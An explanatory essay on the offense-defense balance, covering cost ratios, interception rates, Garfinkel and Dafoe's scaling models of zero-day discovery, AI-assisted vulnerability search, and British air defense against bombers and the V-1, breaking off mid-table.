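# Offense-defense balance shifts as evidence for forecasting the risks of autonomous systems

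## What is the offense-defense balance, and how is it measured?

The offense-defense balance compares the resources an attacker needs to succeed with the resources a defender needs to prevent it, in a given setting. Political scientists developed the idea in the 1970s to explain why war is more likely at some times than at others. Computer security researchers later borrowed it, and more recently people who study artificial intelligence have used it to ask whether AI will help attackers or defenders more.

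Bombers, ballistic missiles, computer worms and cheap attack drones were each once a new way of attacking. Defenders found an effective answer to some new methods within months or years, but only a partial answer or none to others. Such cases offer some evidence for forecasting the risks of autonomous systems, meaning weapons or software agents that select and carry out steps of their task without a person directing each one. But to compare a bomber with a computer worm, a forecaster has to measure the same thing in both cases, and writers on the subject have used "balance" to mean several different things.

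### From a theory of war to a ratio of costs

The political scientist Robert Jervis gave offense-defense theory its classic form in 1978. *Strategic Impacts of the Cyber Offense/Defense Balance*, by Huntley and Shives, traces the theory to two variables in his work: whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and whether offense or defense has the advantage. Jervis defined advantage in two ways. One is whether a state must spend more or less than a dollar on defense to offset each dollar its rival spends on offensive forces. The other is whether, with the forces already in hand, it is better to attack first or wait to be attacked. When offense costs less than defense, states buy offensive arms even if they only want safety, their neighbors arm in response, and it is hard to tell whether a state is arming out of fear or aggression.

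Van Evera (1998), in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, proposed measuring the balance by either the probability that a determined aggressor could conquer a target with comparable resources, or the resource advantage the aggressor would need for a given chance of success. He thought conquest is almost never easier than defense, so he used "offense dominant" to mean only that attack is easier than usual. Many later claims about offense dominance are hard to interpret because it is unclear whether they mean that attack is easier than defense or only easier than usual. This confusion matters because Van Evera found that leaders' beliefs about the balance affect the risk of war even more than the actual balance does.

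Also in 1998, Charles Glaser and Chaim Kaufmann turned Jervis's budget question into a ratio: the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory, divided by the cost of the forces a defender needs to hold it. If taking a province would cost $300 million and holding it would cost $100 million, the ratio is 3, which favors the defender. A ratio below 1 favors the attacker. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) similarly defines the balance in computer networks as the comparative investment each side needs to win.

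In practice, few people can estimate both the attacker's and the defender's spending. Huntley and Shives cite one estimate for cyber operations, in which defenders spend $1.32 for every $1 attackers spend in a general model, and $4.30 and $7 in two case studies. Slayton (2017), in *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, reached the opposite result for Stuxnet, the malicious software that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment. Stuxnet probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran, largely because they needed detailed intelligence about the centrifuges, and it set the program back by less than three months. These costs are hard to estimate partly because of secrecy. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that published estimates of what an offensive cyber operation costs differ by a factor of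 a million.

### Hitting a target and winning a war

Even a well-measured offense-defense balance applies to only one level of a conflict. The tactical balance concerns whether a drone hits its target, the operational balance whether a campaign gains ground or destroys its intended targets, and the strategic balance whether the other side permanently loses territory or surrenders. Van Evera used "offense" only for taking and holding territory, so he did not count attacks that destroy something and then withdraw.

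The offense-defense balance can differ widely between levels, as drones in Ukraine show. In *Is the Age of Drones Really the Age of Poor Maneuver?*, Salinas and LeVay (2026) describe weapons that kill individual soldiers and destroy vehicles with precision but have contributed to a stalemate. They judge that drones cannot yet destroy a brigade or a division. Fried, in a 2025 analysis for the Hudson Institute, calls drone swarms a tactical revolution but doubts their long-term strategic importance, because countermeasures (technologies, tactics or organizations fielded to defeat a particular method of attack) are developing so fast. A measure based only on hits on vehicles would favor offense in Ukraine, even though a map of the front line suggests that defense has the upper hand, since cheap drones also make it very dangerous to advance.

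### What one can count

Because total costs are so hard to find, the practical course is to measure smaller quantities that armies and security firms do record. The most familiar is the interception rate, the share of attacking aircraft, missiles or drones that the defense destroys or disables. What people on the ground feel is the leak-through, the number of attacks that get past:

leak-through = attacks launched × (1 − interception rate)

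| Launched | Interception rate | Leak-through |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 80% | 200 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 500 |
| 5,000 | 80% | 1,000 |
| 5,000 | 98% | 100 |

A fall in the interception rate from 90% to 80% doubles the number of drones that get through, from 10% to 20% of those launched. The same ten-point fall has less effect when the defense is weaker. A fall from 50% to 40% increases the number getting through by only a fifth. Arrivals also rise in proportion to launches if the interception rate stays constant, so a defender facing five times as many launches would have to raise its rate from 90% to 98% to keep the damage the same. Damage to cities can therefore increase even while the interception rate holds steady or rises.

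The cost-exchange ratio compares the two sides' costs by dividing the attacker's cost per attack by the defender's cost of stopping it. If a drone costs $50,000 and the defender fires an average of two $500,000 missiles to bring it down, the ratio is 0.05, so the attacker spends five cents for every dollar the defender spends. The attacker's cost per hit also depends on the interception rate. At 90% interception, an average of ten drones must fly for one to get through, so a hit costs $500,000. At 80%, a hit costs $250,000.

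Even at a ratio of 0.05, spending $1 million to save a $100 million power station is worthwhile for the defender as long as the missiles last, though such a ratio may be ruinous over a long war. Slayton makes a similar point about attackers. Both sides valued Iran's nuclear program at much more than either spent on Stuxnet, so a poor cost ratio would not necessarily have deterred a determined attacker.

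The remaining measure, countermeasure lag, is the time from an attack method's first effective large-scale use until defenders have countered it. Prototypes and isolated strikes do not count as first use. If nobody has countered a method yet, we know only that its lag is longer than the time elapsed so far. Leaving out such cases makes defenders look quicker than they are.

### The same measures in software

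In computer security, a software flaw is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make it do something its owner does not want, and a patch is a change that removes the flaw. A zero-day is a flaw that attackers exploit before a patch is available, so even diligent users have nothing to install. The patch gap is the time between when a patch is released and when users install it. Attackers do well during this gap because the patch can show them where to look for the flaw.

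Slayton describes the contest as a race to find flaws scattered at random through a system, which the attacker wants to exploit and the defender wants to patch. The larger and more complex the system, the less likely the defender is to find every flaw first. But *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* starts from the finding that there are already more flaws than attackers have the capacity to exploit, so a shortage of flaws is not what limits them.

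An interception rate for cyber attacks would be the share of attempted intrusions that fail. It is less reliable than the interception rate for air defense, because radar operators can count incoming drones while many intrusion attempts go unnoticed. The rate also depends on what counts as a successful defense. In *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), AI agents attacked and defended computers in live contests. When a successful defense also had to keep the service available, the difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers' rate of breaking in was not statistically significant. Hospitals and banks have to meet that stricter standard because their systems must keep running.

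### When an attack counts as countered

An attack method is countered when a fielded defense has sharply cut its success rate, or made it too costly to continue, and attackers have not restored it. People tend to forget the last condition. Stephen Biddle, a political scientist at Columbia University, gives an example in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), an article for Military Times. In June 2022 the United States supplied Ukraine with HIMARS launchers, which fire long-range GPS-guided rockets. By August 2023 Russian forces were routinely jamming the signal, and the rockets had become much less accurate. Jamming is a countermeasure, but showing that it countered the rockets would require hit rates from before and after, and some assurance that Ukraine and its suppliers had not found a way around it. Biddle describes several such rounds of adaptation by both sides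 in the first eighteen months of the war.

A countermeasure can also exist but do little good because it isn't deployed widely enough. If an interceptor destroys 90% of the drones it engages, but the defender has only enough interceptors to engage a tenth of the drones launched, the overall interception rate is 9%. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022), in *Will the Drone Always Get Through?*, found that armed drones weighing more than 600 kilograms have no systematic advantage over integrated air defense, a linked network of radars and missiles. Against countries without such a network, the same drones may work well for years, even though the defense is already on the market. Similarly, after a vendor releases a patch, the software flaw remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed it.

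### Objections

Many specialists doubt that a single offense-defense balance exists. Lohn collected nine arguments for an offensive advantage in cyber conflict and nine for a defensive one, and concluded that the field has too many aspects for a single answer. The term can refer to the likelihood of war, money, damage, one state's power to coerce another, or the inconvenience of remembering passwords. Slayton holds that one can assess the balance only for specific operations with specific goals between specific adversaries.

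This objection is correct, but a forecaster loses little by accepting it. Lohn suggests asking which way a new technology shifts the balance rather than who is ahead. A forecaster can answer that for a single kind of attack on a single kind of target, without judging cyberspace as a whole. The answer may differ between a large bank and a small hospital, so the forecaster has to specify the defender.

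*Rebuilding the foundations of offense-defense theory* (Biddle, 2001) builds a theory of the balance around strategic and tactical choices and reports that it outperformed the older theory, which centered on technology. Armies that disperse, take cover and conceal themselves lose much less to new weapons than the weapons' specifications suggest. The Military Times article applies this to Ukraine. Germany lost 113% of its starting number of tanks in 1943 alone, while Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half of theirs in a year and a half, which many observers took as the end of the tank. Artillery caused about two casualties per hundred rounds in the First World War, three in the Second and roughly eight in Ukraine, which Biddle sees as steady growth. But the rate in Ukraine is more than double that of the Second World War, and it depends on the Ukrainian Defense Ministry's count of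 Russian casualties and on an assumption that artillery caused 85% of them.

Salinas and LeVay extend the argument to drones, though in 2025 they saw drones as more revolutionary. They compare drones to medieval cavalry, which they say dominated because the disciplined infantry of Rome had disappeared. They argue that drones do well in Ukraine because Russian forces cannot maneuver or control the air, and that a more capable army would suffer less from them. But Davis (2025) argues in *Drones and the Changing Character of War* that cheap drones in large numbers have transformed war, and a Carnegie Endowment paper (2026) calls the trends in Ukraine a revolution in military affairs, meaning a structural change in how wars work. The Carnegie paper also cites the trouble that Iran's drones recently gave American and Gulf forces. This complicates the view that drones succeed because of Russian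 incompetence, though Salinas and LeVay were writing about ground combat, and strikes across the Gulf are a different problem.

The measures above remain valid despite this dispute because they record results. An interception rate from a real war already reflects the crews' training, tactics and mistakes. But Biddle's argument does weaken inferences from one war to another, since a rate achieved against one army may depend as much on that army as on the weapon.

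Another objection is that technologies can't be sorted into offensive and defensive ones because both sides can use the same tool. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the standard example of software that detects flaws, which helps owners fix them and intruders exploit them. This is a serious problem for Jervis's theory, since Jervis wanted states to infer each other's intentions from the weapons they bought. It matters less for measurement, because one can give both sides the tool and count how many attacks succeed, though the result may change as both keep investing. The more serious mistake in measurement is to account for only one side's progress. Calcara and colleagues complain that writers on future drones imagine much better drones flying against today's air defenses.

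A narrower version of the balance survives these objections. It is the claim that a specific method of attack, used against a specific kind of defender, became more or less expensive per success over a specific period. Checking such a claim for drones and missiles requires the number of launches, the interception rate, and the price of an attack and of stopping one. For software, it requires the number of successful intrusions, their cost to the attacker, and the patch gap. If Russia's cost per drone hit in Ukraine fell, that would be good evidence about drone attacks on defenders equipped and trained like Ukraine's, and weaker evidence about attacks on anyone else.

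## Why might an attacker's advantage fade as both sides invest?

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that the ratio of attack spending to defense spending needed for a successful attack often changes as both budgets grow, even if neither side invents anything. For example, if an attacker must spend $3 million to overcome $1 million of defense, overcoming $100 million of defense may take more or less than $300 million. In the two cases they worked out in full, growth helps the attacker at first and the defender later. This matters for AI because much of what AI offers armies and hackers is more of something they already have, such as drones or searches through code.

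### Outcomes as a function of spending

Garfinkel and Dafoe start from a contest success function, a formula that economists use to relate the effort rivals put into a contest to its expected result. If A is the attacker's investment, D the defender's, and S a measure of how well the attack succeeds, then

E[S] = F(A, D)

where E[S] is the average success to expect. Investment can mean dollars, soldiers or hours of searching. Success can mean territory taken, missiles that hit, or software flaws that only the attacker knows.

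This function gives both of Van Evera's measures, which are the attacker's success at a given spending ratio and the ratio needed for a given level of success. For the second, Garfinkel and Dafoe divide the defender's spending by the least the attacker could spend to reach that level. A higher number therefore means an easier attack, whereas in Glaser and Kaufmann's ratio it means a harder one.

Scaling is how either measure changes as the defender's investment D grows. Garfinkel and Dafoe call a rise offensive scaling and a fall defensive scaling. In offensive-then-defensive scaling, the measure rises while investment is low enough and falls once it is high enough.

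### Holding a front

In a model of a ground invasion, the attacker can strike at any of N points along a front. The defender doesn't know which it will choose, so it spreads its total force D evenly, with D/N at each point. The attacker fills one point with the largest force that can usefully fit there, because vehicles packed any more densely get in each other's way and make an easy artillery target. It then fills the next point, and so on until it runs out of troops. Cover gives the defender an advantage, so the attacker needs B times the defender's force at a point to break through. A military rule of thumb puts B at three. The force that breaks through at each point is the attacker's force there minus B times the defender's, or zero if that is negative, and S is the total across all points.

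Garfinkel and Dafoe plotted a front of ten points with B = 2, counting forces in units of the most that can fit at one point. With equal forces, their formula gives these results:

| Force on each side | Points attacked | Defenders at each point | Force that breaks through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.5 | 0 |

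With one unit each, the attacker can concentrate its whole force on a point that the defender holds with a tenth of a unit. With five units each, the defender has half a unit at every point, which is enough to stop even a full-strength assault. Extra troops then don't help the attacker. Even with ten units against five, it could attack every point on the front at full strength without breaking through.

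Garfinkel and Dafoe illustrate this with the Maginot Line, fortifications that France did not extend along its Belgian border, partly because of cost, and that Germany went around in 1940. They suggest that the defense would plausibly have done notably better if both sides had had twice the resources, though this is a guess. They also cite a 1991 model by Stephen Biddle and colleagues, with several dozen parameters, in which the attacker's advantage also rises and then falls as both sides invest more. This makes the pattern look less like an artifact of a simple formula, but the evidence still comes from a model.

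### Searching for unknown flaws

In the software case, a program contains N flaws and both sides look for them. The defender fixes what it finds, so the attacker's zero-days are the flaws it has found and the defender has missed. Garfinkel and Dafoe assume that the two sides' discoveries are independent, that nobody adds new flaws in the meantime, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort until none are left. If one unit of effort finds one flaw on average, then

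E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first factor is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share that the defender has missed.

Suppose, for illustration, that there are 100 flaws and each side independently finds any given flaw with probability p. For each flaw, the probability that the attacker finds it and the defender misses it is p(1 − p), so the attacker holds 100·p·(1 − p) zero-days on average.

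| Probability p | Attacker finds | Defender has missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 30 | 21 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 |
| 0.7 | 70 | 21 |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 0 |

This is Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula with N = 100 and A = D = 100p. Their other measure gives the same figures. The attacker needs about 1.1 units of effort to expect one zero-day when the defender spends 10 units, 2 when the defender spends 50, and 10 when the defender spends 90. The defender therefore spends 9, 25 and 9 times as much as the attacker.

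As p rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of the attacker's discoveries that stay secret falls from 90% to 10%. The number of zero-days still rises at first because the attacker finds so many more flaws.

Assuming that each unit of effort finds the same number of flaws makes defense look easier than it is, since the last flaws are usually the hardest to find. If each unit instead found 1% of the remaining flaws, finding half of them would take 69 units, finding 90% would take 230, and finding 99% would take 460. The attacker's stock would still rise and then fall, but the fall would take much more effort and the stock would never quite reach zero. Garfinkel and Dafoe also tried diminishing returns and found that the basic mechanism still worked.

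### Which attacks fit the pattern

Garfinkel and Dafoe list four conditions that together guarantee offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- A defender who fully covers a point stops the attack there.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At some lower level of investment, the attacker can find a point with thin coverage.
- The attack as a whole succeeds if it succeeds somewhere, and fails if it fails everywhere.

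Missile defense probably fails the requirement that the defender can cover every point. Suppose a ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles, each interceptor hits its missile with probability P, and each missile that survives hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

E[S] = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

With one interceptor per missile, P = 0.8 and Q = 1, 10 missiles produce 2 hits, 100 produce 20 and 1,000 produce 200. Equal growth on both sides always helps the attacker. The ship could prevent this only by launching enough interceptors to block every path, but they would probably interfere with or destroy one another before they became that dense.

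Defensive drones might do better against a drone swarm because they can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible, but far from certain, that defenders would later gain the advantage. They considered only drones fighting drones, so their conclusion applies less to a defense that relies on guns.

### What the software result depends on

The attacker's stock of flaws falls only if both sides search the same pool and increase their spending together, defenders act on what they find, and programmers do not quickly add new flaws. The table shows how many flaws are open to the attacker in the 100-flaw example when one condition changes at a time.

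| Case | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four conditions hold | 9 | 25 | 9 |
| Defender never searches the code that holds 20 of the flaws | 9.2 | 30 | 25.2 |
| Defender fixes only half of what it finds | 9.5 | 37.5 | 49.5 |
| Defender stays at 0.1 while the attacker reaches p | 9 | 45 | 81 |
| Pool grows in step with p, from 100 to 500 to 900 | 9 | 125 | 81 |

Attackers have good reason to look for flaws where defenders don't. Chauvin, in *Vulnerabilities and exploits*, notes that they concentrate on code that defenders are known not to have covered by fuzzing, which means feeding a program many varied inputs until it crashes. The attacker's advantage shrinks when both sides find the same flaws. If their discoveries had a correlation of 0.4, the attacker would hold 15 flaws at p = 0.5 instead of 25.

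Research on human searchers suggested, though not conclusively, that two parties seldom find the same flaw. AI may be changing that. *Нашли дыру в Linux с помощью ИИ — забудьте о секретности* (Antipov, 2026) reports that developers of the kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, now treat flaws found with AI as publicly known, because different researchers regularly find the same ones almost at once, sometimes on the same day. *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) describes duplicates at curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, where several people run the same AI tools. *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that people were publicly discussing a third of the nearly 1,000 Linux flaws that an OpenAI model found.

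This is decent evidence of overlap among people who report flaws. Attackers keep their discoveries secret, so nobody can count how many of them defenders have also found. An attacker using a different model may find fewer of the same flaws. Overlap also means that an attacker could find a flaw on the same day as the person who reports it, which leaves little time to fix it.

If defenders fix a share f of what they find, the attacker's stock is 100·p·(1 − f·p). When f is one half or less, this stock never falls as both sides search harder. In *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, Schneier (2026) thinks AI search favors defenders, but he assumes they can write patches and get them to users quickly.

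Patches are often released quickly but installed slowly. Lohn and Jackson (2022), in *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields?*, report that about 80% of flaws had a patch on the day of disclosure, but that after a hundred days only about half of all machines had the patches for half of all flaws. A machine that never gets patched is worse off when defenders find flaws, because each patch also guides attackers to the flaw it fixes. If attackers can exploit every patch, such a machine is open to every flaw that either side has found. In the illustration, that is 19 flaws at p = 0.1, 75 at p = 0.5 and 99 at p = 0.9. Many organizations are close to this position. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks.

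Cheaper search tools are available to both attackers and defenders, but they help only those who use them. Defenders who don't invest while attackers improve never reach the part of the curve where investment favors defense. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* mainly objects that reasoning from the model assumes defenders will notice the risk and invest in time, when a large share of companies do neither.

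Programmers add to the pool of flaws with every new feature, and sometimes with the fixes themselves. If attackers and defenders both go from p = 0.5 to p = 0.9, the defender gains only if the pool grows less than 2.8-fold in the meantime. In *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026), the backlog stays the same when AI speeds up attack and defense fourfold and flaws also arrive four times as fast. AI could help refill the pool if it writes code that people no longer understand, a risk that Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* mentions in a footnote. But defenders can search new code before they release it, when most attackers cannot see it.

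The model also works only if the pool of undiscovered flaws can run out. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, says that "the defects are finite" and that its AI search has turned up no flaw that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Lohn and Jackson's figures are less encouraging. The rate at which searchers find new flaws falls over time as a power law, t^(−α). For basic fuzzing, α is between 2 and 4, so the total levels off and faster fuzzing only reaches it sooner. For a crowd of human searchers, α is about 0.4, so ten times as much searching finds about four times as many flaws, and the data show no leveling off. Mozilla's finding that AI now matches the best humans doesn't show that the pool is nearly empty, because humans had not come close to exhausting it.

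### Adding layers

Defenders may benefit from scale even if flaws never run out. Lohn (2026), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, considers a target behind n separate defenses, such as passwords, firewalls and intrusion detectors. If each fails against a given attack with probability q, and K attacks are independent of one another, the chance of at least one breach is

1 − (1 − q^n)^K

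With five attacks and ten layers of defense, each layer can fail 43% of the time and the chance of a breach is one in a thousand. If attacks rise a millionfold, to five million, 27 such layers keep the chance the same.

That result assumes that layers fail independently and that attackers do not learn. Lohn also considers the case where a layer stays broken once an attacker has beaten it. The attempts needed then grow only in proportion to the number of layers, and the defender has to catch the intruder along the way. With 100,000 attackers, 15 layers that take about 20 tries each, and a 5% chance of detection per try, the chance of any breach is just under 5%. Doubling the number of layers reduces it to less than one in ten million. The results are much more sensitive to speed. If AI helps attackers get through layers faster without helping defenders detect them faster, the advantage of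 layering shrinks quickly. Each layer also costs money and gets in the way of people's work, so a small firm may not be able to afford 15, let alone 27.

### The pull back toward equilibrium

Another argument for expecting the advantage to fade is an economic comparison with peak oil. In the early 2000s, many books and documentaries predicted that oil would run short and economies would collapse. The price did reach a record in 2008, but the collapse never came, because people found more oil, used less of it or switched to something else. The forecasters had left out these responses. For example, if oil rises from $100 to $200 a barrel and a plastics maker can use vegetable oil for $150, its cost per barrel rises by $50 instead of $100.

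People who fear new weapons may be overlooking how defenders would respond. Suppose $10,000 worth of drones could destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier. The navy would protect its carriers rather than keep losing them, as long as some effective protection cost less than the ships. The more valuable the target, the more kinds of protection its owner can afford.

Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* lists similar pressures on hackers. If AI makes one step of an attack easy, the other steps become the bottleneck. Attackers run out of easy victims, every attempt risks exposing the method, and a wave of attacks prompts potential victims to tighten their security. One expert in it says that ransomware gangs rush to use an easily exploited new flaw and run out of vulnerable victims within a couple of weeks.

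The peak-oil argument implies only that damage has an upper limit, which is a weaker claim than Garfinkel and Dafoe's. If the navy spends $500 million on guns to stop $10,000 worth of drones, it keeps its ship, but the attacker has still forced it to spend far more than the drones cost. So a shift toward offense can last even if hardly any attacks succeed.

Critics also reply that the argument depends on the unproven assumption that a countermeasure will stay cheap relative to what it protects. When it doesn't, owners give up what they were protecting. A navy might stop sending carriers near hostile coasts, for example, or a small company might close. A modest change in the cost of attack can therefore lead to a new stable arrangement instead of a return to the old one.

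The Golden Gate Institute expects rapid change to favor attackers, because defenders have to test new tools before relying on them and attackers don't. The advantage should last until the pace of change slows, which may not happen. Slow adjustment is worst when one successful attack does irreversible damage. Most companies can recover from a break-in and most cities from a drone raid, so the economic argument is fairly strong in those cases, but it is weak for an attack that leaves nobody able to adapt.

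### A direction without a date

The curve in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model is plotted against investment, not time. To get a date from it, a forecaster would need to know how fast both sides' effort is growing and how far along the curve they are now. Counting the attacker's zero-days is not enough to locate them on the curve, because the same count can occur before and after the attacker's advantage peaks. In the 100-flaw illustration, the attacker holds 21 zero-days at p = 0.3, before the peak, and again at p = 0.7, after it.

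Working out p requires knowing the size of the pool, which nobody does. Overlap between searchers gives a rough estimate. If two independent teams each find 30 flaws and 9 are the same, the pool probably holds about 100. But teams using the same AI model will find the same flaws even in a much larger pool, so the estimate will be too low. The duplicates that Linux developers see could mean that flaws are running out, or only that everyone is using similar tools.

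Chauvin guesses that AI and earlier methods have already found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code that people searched with Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that Mozilla used on Firefox. That would put this code past the peak of the curve, though Chauvin says such estimates are difficult. Code that nobody has searched is still at the beginning of the curve.

The model also leaves out delay, since Garfinkel and Dafoe treat a conflict as a single round in which both sides commit everything at once. They suspect that several rounds would give the same pattern but had not explored this in depth. They call the short-term effect of automated search ambiguous, since more searching helps attackers at first while more overlap helps defenders.

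The dates people offer come from judgments about how quickly others will fix their software. Chauvin expects a bumpy 2026 and 2027 because users install patches slowly. According to a summary by Samuel (2026) in *L'efficacité des LLMs pour la recherche de vulnérabilités*, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the Linux kernel, told a conference in August 2026 to expect about 18 busy months, which would last until early 2028.

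## Which attacks from the air were countered, and how quickly?

Air defense records show when attacks were countered, which a scaling model cannot, because defenders counted incoming aircraft and missiles and noted when their results changed. Between 1915 and 1944 Britain faced and countered four new forms of air attack: airships, day bombers, night bombers, and the V-1 flying bomb. Countering them took from about two months to more than three years. Only the V-2 rocket, which followed in September 1944, had no effective counter.

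### The bomber

In November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former prime minister and then a senior member of the cabinet, told the House of Commons that "the bomber will always get through." He said that no power on earth could protect the man in the street from bombs, and that the only defense was to bomb the enemy's cities faster.

The forecast rested on speed and warning time. *The bomber will always get through* (Hendrix, 2020) explains that multi-engine bombers then had a slight performance advantage over fighters, and that before radar few people expected fighters to intercept them in time. Suppose a bomber flies at 200 miles an hour and a fighter needs 15 minutes to take off and reach its height. If the defenders first hear the bomber 20 miles away, they have 6 minutes, so only fighters already in the air can reach it, and an air force can keep only a fraction of its fighters in the air.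 If they detect it 100 miles away, they have 30 minutes, and every fighter can wait on the ground until its pilot knows where to go. Baldwin also pointed out that it would be hard to find a few airplanes in a hundred cubic miles of cloud.

Britain had already countered two kinds of air attack by 1932. Jordan's *Invented and Predicted Futures* recounts that German airships raided in 1915 almost without loss. The defenders destroyed one that year, over Belgium, and no more until September 1916, when a pilot with early warning and new incendiary bullets shot one down. Five more fell in the next three months. Countering the airships had taken a little over a year and a half. Countering day bombers took a few months. German Gotha airplanes bombed London in mid-1917, and on August 8 Britain put the capital's guns, aircraft and reporting network under a single commander. Daylight raids became so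 dangerous that the Germans switched to bombing at night.

Britain then dismantled the system, and by January 1920 it had no air defense. It rebuilt slowly from 1923, with a volunteer Observer Corps and huge sound mirrors that picked up the noise of distant engines. In the air exercises of 1934 the mirrors detected every raid, but the warning time varied too much to rely on.

A forecaster in 1932 could therefore have known that warning and central control had beaten day bombers once before, but could not have pointed to radar, which British scientists first demonstrated in February 1935. Baldwin described the balance at the time fairly well, but his forecast assumed that bombers would keep improving while the means of finding them stayed the same. Calcara and colleagues later found the same mistake in writing about drones.

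By 1940 each of Baldwin's assumptions had failed. The Hurricane and the Spitfire were much faster than the bombers they chased. Chain Home, a line of radar stations on the coast, could detect a formation at high altitude while it was still over France. Operators telephoned the readings to a filter room, where staff reconciled conflicting reports into a single track. Controllers then ordered particular squadrons into the air and steered them by radio. The Observer Corps followed the raiders by eye once they had crossed the coast, because the radar faced the sea.

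The Battle of Britain lasted from July 10 to October 31, 1940. By the usual postwar count, Germany lost about 1,700 aircraft and the British fighter force about 900. Germany gave up mass daylight bombing. In the British official history, *The Defence of the United Kingdom*, Collier (1957) thought the defeat in the air left Hitler no choice but to forgo an invasion.

By that measure, the countermeasure lag was under four months. But Britain had spent more than five years building its defense before Germany attacked, so the lag is weak evidence of how long a defender would need if it started work when the first bombers arrived.

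In 1943, German fighters inflicted such heavy losses on American day bombers that the Americans stopped flying deep into Germany without escort. The deep raids resumed in early 1944, when long-range escort fighters became available. By the definition used here, Britain countered the day bomber over its own territory, but Germany did not.

### Bombing at night

Baldwin's forecast held up longer at night. Coastal radar could bring a fighter to within a few miles of a bomber, but the pilot still had to see it in the dark. Germany bombed British cities heavily at night from September 7, 1940 to May 16, 1941. British fighters were beginning to carry their own radar by then, but the raids ended because Germany moved most of its bombers east to attack the Soviet Union, not because it was losing too many of them.

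When Germany resumed heavy raids in January 1944, the defense was much stronger. Collier gives German losses of 7.8% of sorties in January, rising to about 10% in May. In two January raids on London, only about a sixth of the bomb tonnage that landed on Britain hit the city. Counting from September 1940, the defense took more than three years to counter the bombing. This estimate is rough, because Germany sent few bombers in between and its crews had become worse at finding their targets.

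Bombers have to fly repeated raids, so even a small loss rate can destroy most of a force over time. If a force loses 5% of its aircraft on each raid, only 21% survive 30 raids, and at 10% only 4% do. Hendrix notes that more than 55,500 men of the British bomber force died, and that a crew member was more likely to die than to complete a tour of 25 or 30 flights. Baldwin was literally right that some bombers would always get through, but he missed that a defense could make a campaign's losses too high to sustain while stopping only a small share of each raid.

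That reasoning fails for a weapon that flies only once. A defense that destroys 10% of one-way weapons prevents about 10% of the damage, and the attacker would have lost those weapons anyway.

### The V-1 flying bomb

The V-1 was a small pilotless jet aircraft with a warhead of about a ton. An autopilot corrected by a magnetic compass kept it on course, and a device sent it into a dive after a preset distance. On the night of June 12, 1944, German troops in northern France launched ten, of which four reached England. The sustained attack began on June 15, and about 100 a day soon came within range of the defenses.

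Britain had a plan ready. Intelligence reports of new long-range weapons had been arriving since late 1942, and in December 1943 the Air Ministry asked Roderick Hill, the air marshal in charge of Britain's air defenses, to prepare for pilotless aircraft. Hill's *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command* (1948) describes the plan's three layers south of London: fighters over the Channel and the coast, a belt of guns on the North Downs, and a barrage of balloons trailing steel cables.

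The plan was based on the wrong altitude. The Air Ministry expected the bombs to fly at 7,500 feet and later lowered its estimate to 6,000, but they arrived at 2,000 to 3,000 feet. Hill had warned in the plan that this would be the worst height for the guns. Light guns could not reach that high, and crews could not turn the heavy guns by hand fast enough to follow a bomb.

The guns were also in the wrong place. Planners had put them in folds of the hills to shield their radar from German jamming, which never came, and the surrounding ground filled the radar screens with false echoes. Fighters were allowed to chase a bomb into the gun belt, and the gunners then had to stop firing. Pilots complained that their own side was shooting at them. On July 10 Hill decided to ban fighters from the belt because he was convinced that results would otherwise not improve and might get worse.

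### Moving the guns

On July 13 a staff officer, Geoffrey Ambler, proposed moving every gun to the coast. Hill agreed that afternoon and gave the order without consulting the Air Staff, which later told him he would be personally responsible for the result. The move involved 23,000 people and about 60,000 tons of stores and ammunition. The heavy guns were ready to fire by dawn on July 17.

Collier gives the V-1s that the defenses destroyed each week as a percentage of those they observed. This leaves out bombs that crashed or strayed before coming into range, which made up about a third of all launches in the first five weeks.

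| Period in 1944 | Share of observed V-1s destroyed |
|---|---|
| Week before July 6 | 41% |
| July 6–13 | 57% |
| First week after the guns moved | 50% |
| Third week of August | 74% |
| Following week | 62% |
| Last days of launches from France | 83% |

The share of bombs destroyed fell at first after the move. Fighters destroyed fewer because the guns now split their area in two, and the guns did not yet make up the difference. Comparing only the weeks just before and after would have made the move look like a mistake, because the week before had been unusually favorable, with good weather and a lighter attack, probably because British bombers had hit a V-1 storage depot on July 7. Over the whole five weeks before the move, the defenses destroyed an average of 42% of the bombs.

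The longer series shows which weapon made the difference. The percentages below are based on Collier and Hill's totals for each phase, again as shares of the bombs observed.

| | June 12–July 15 | July 16–Sept. 5 | Sept. 16–Jan. 14 | March 3–29, 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
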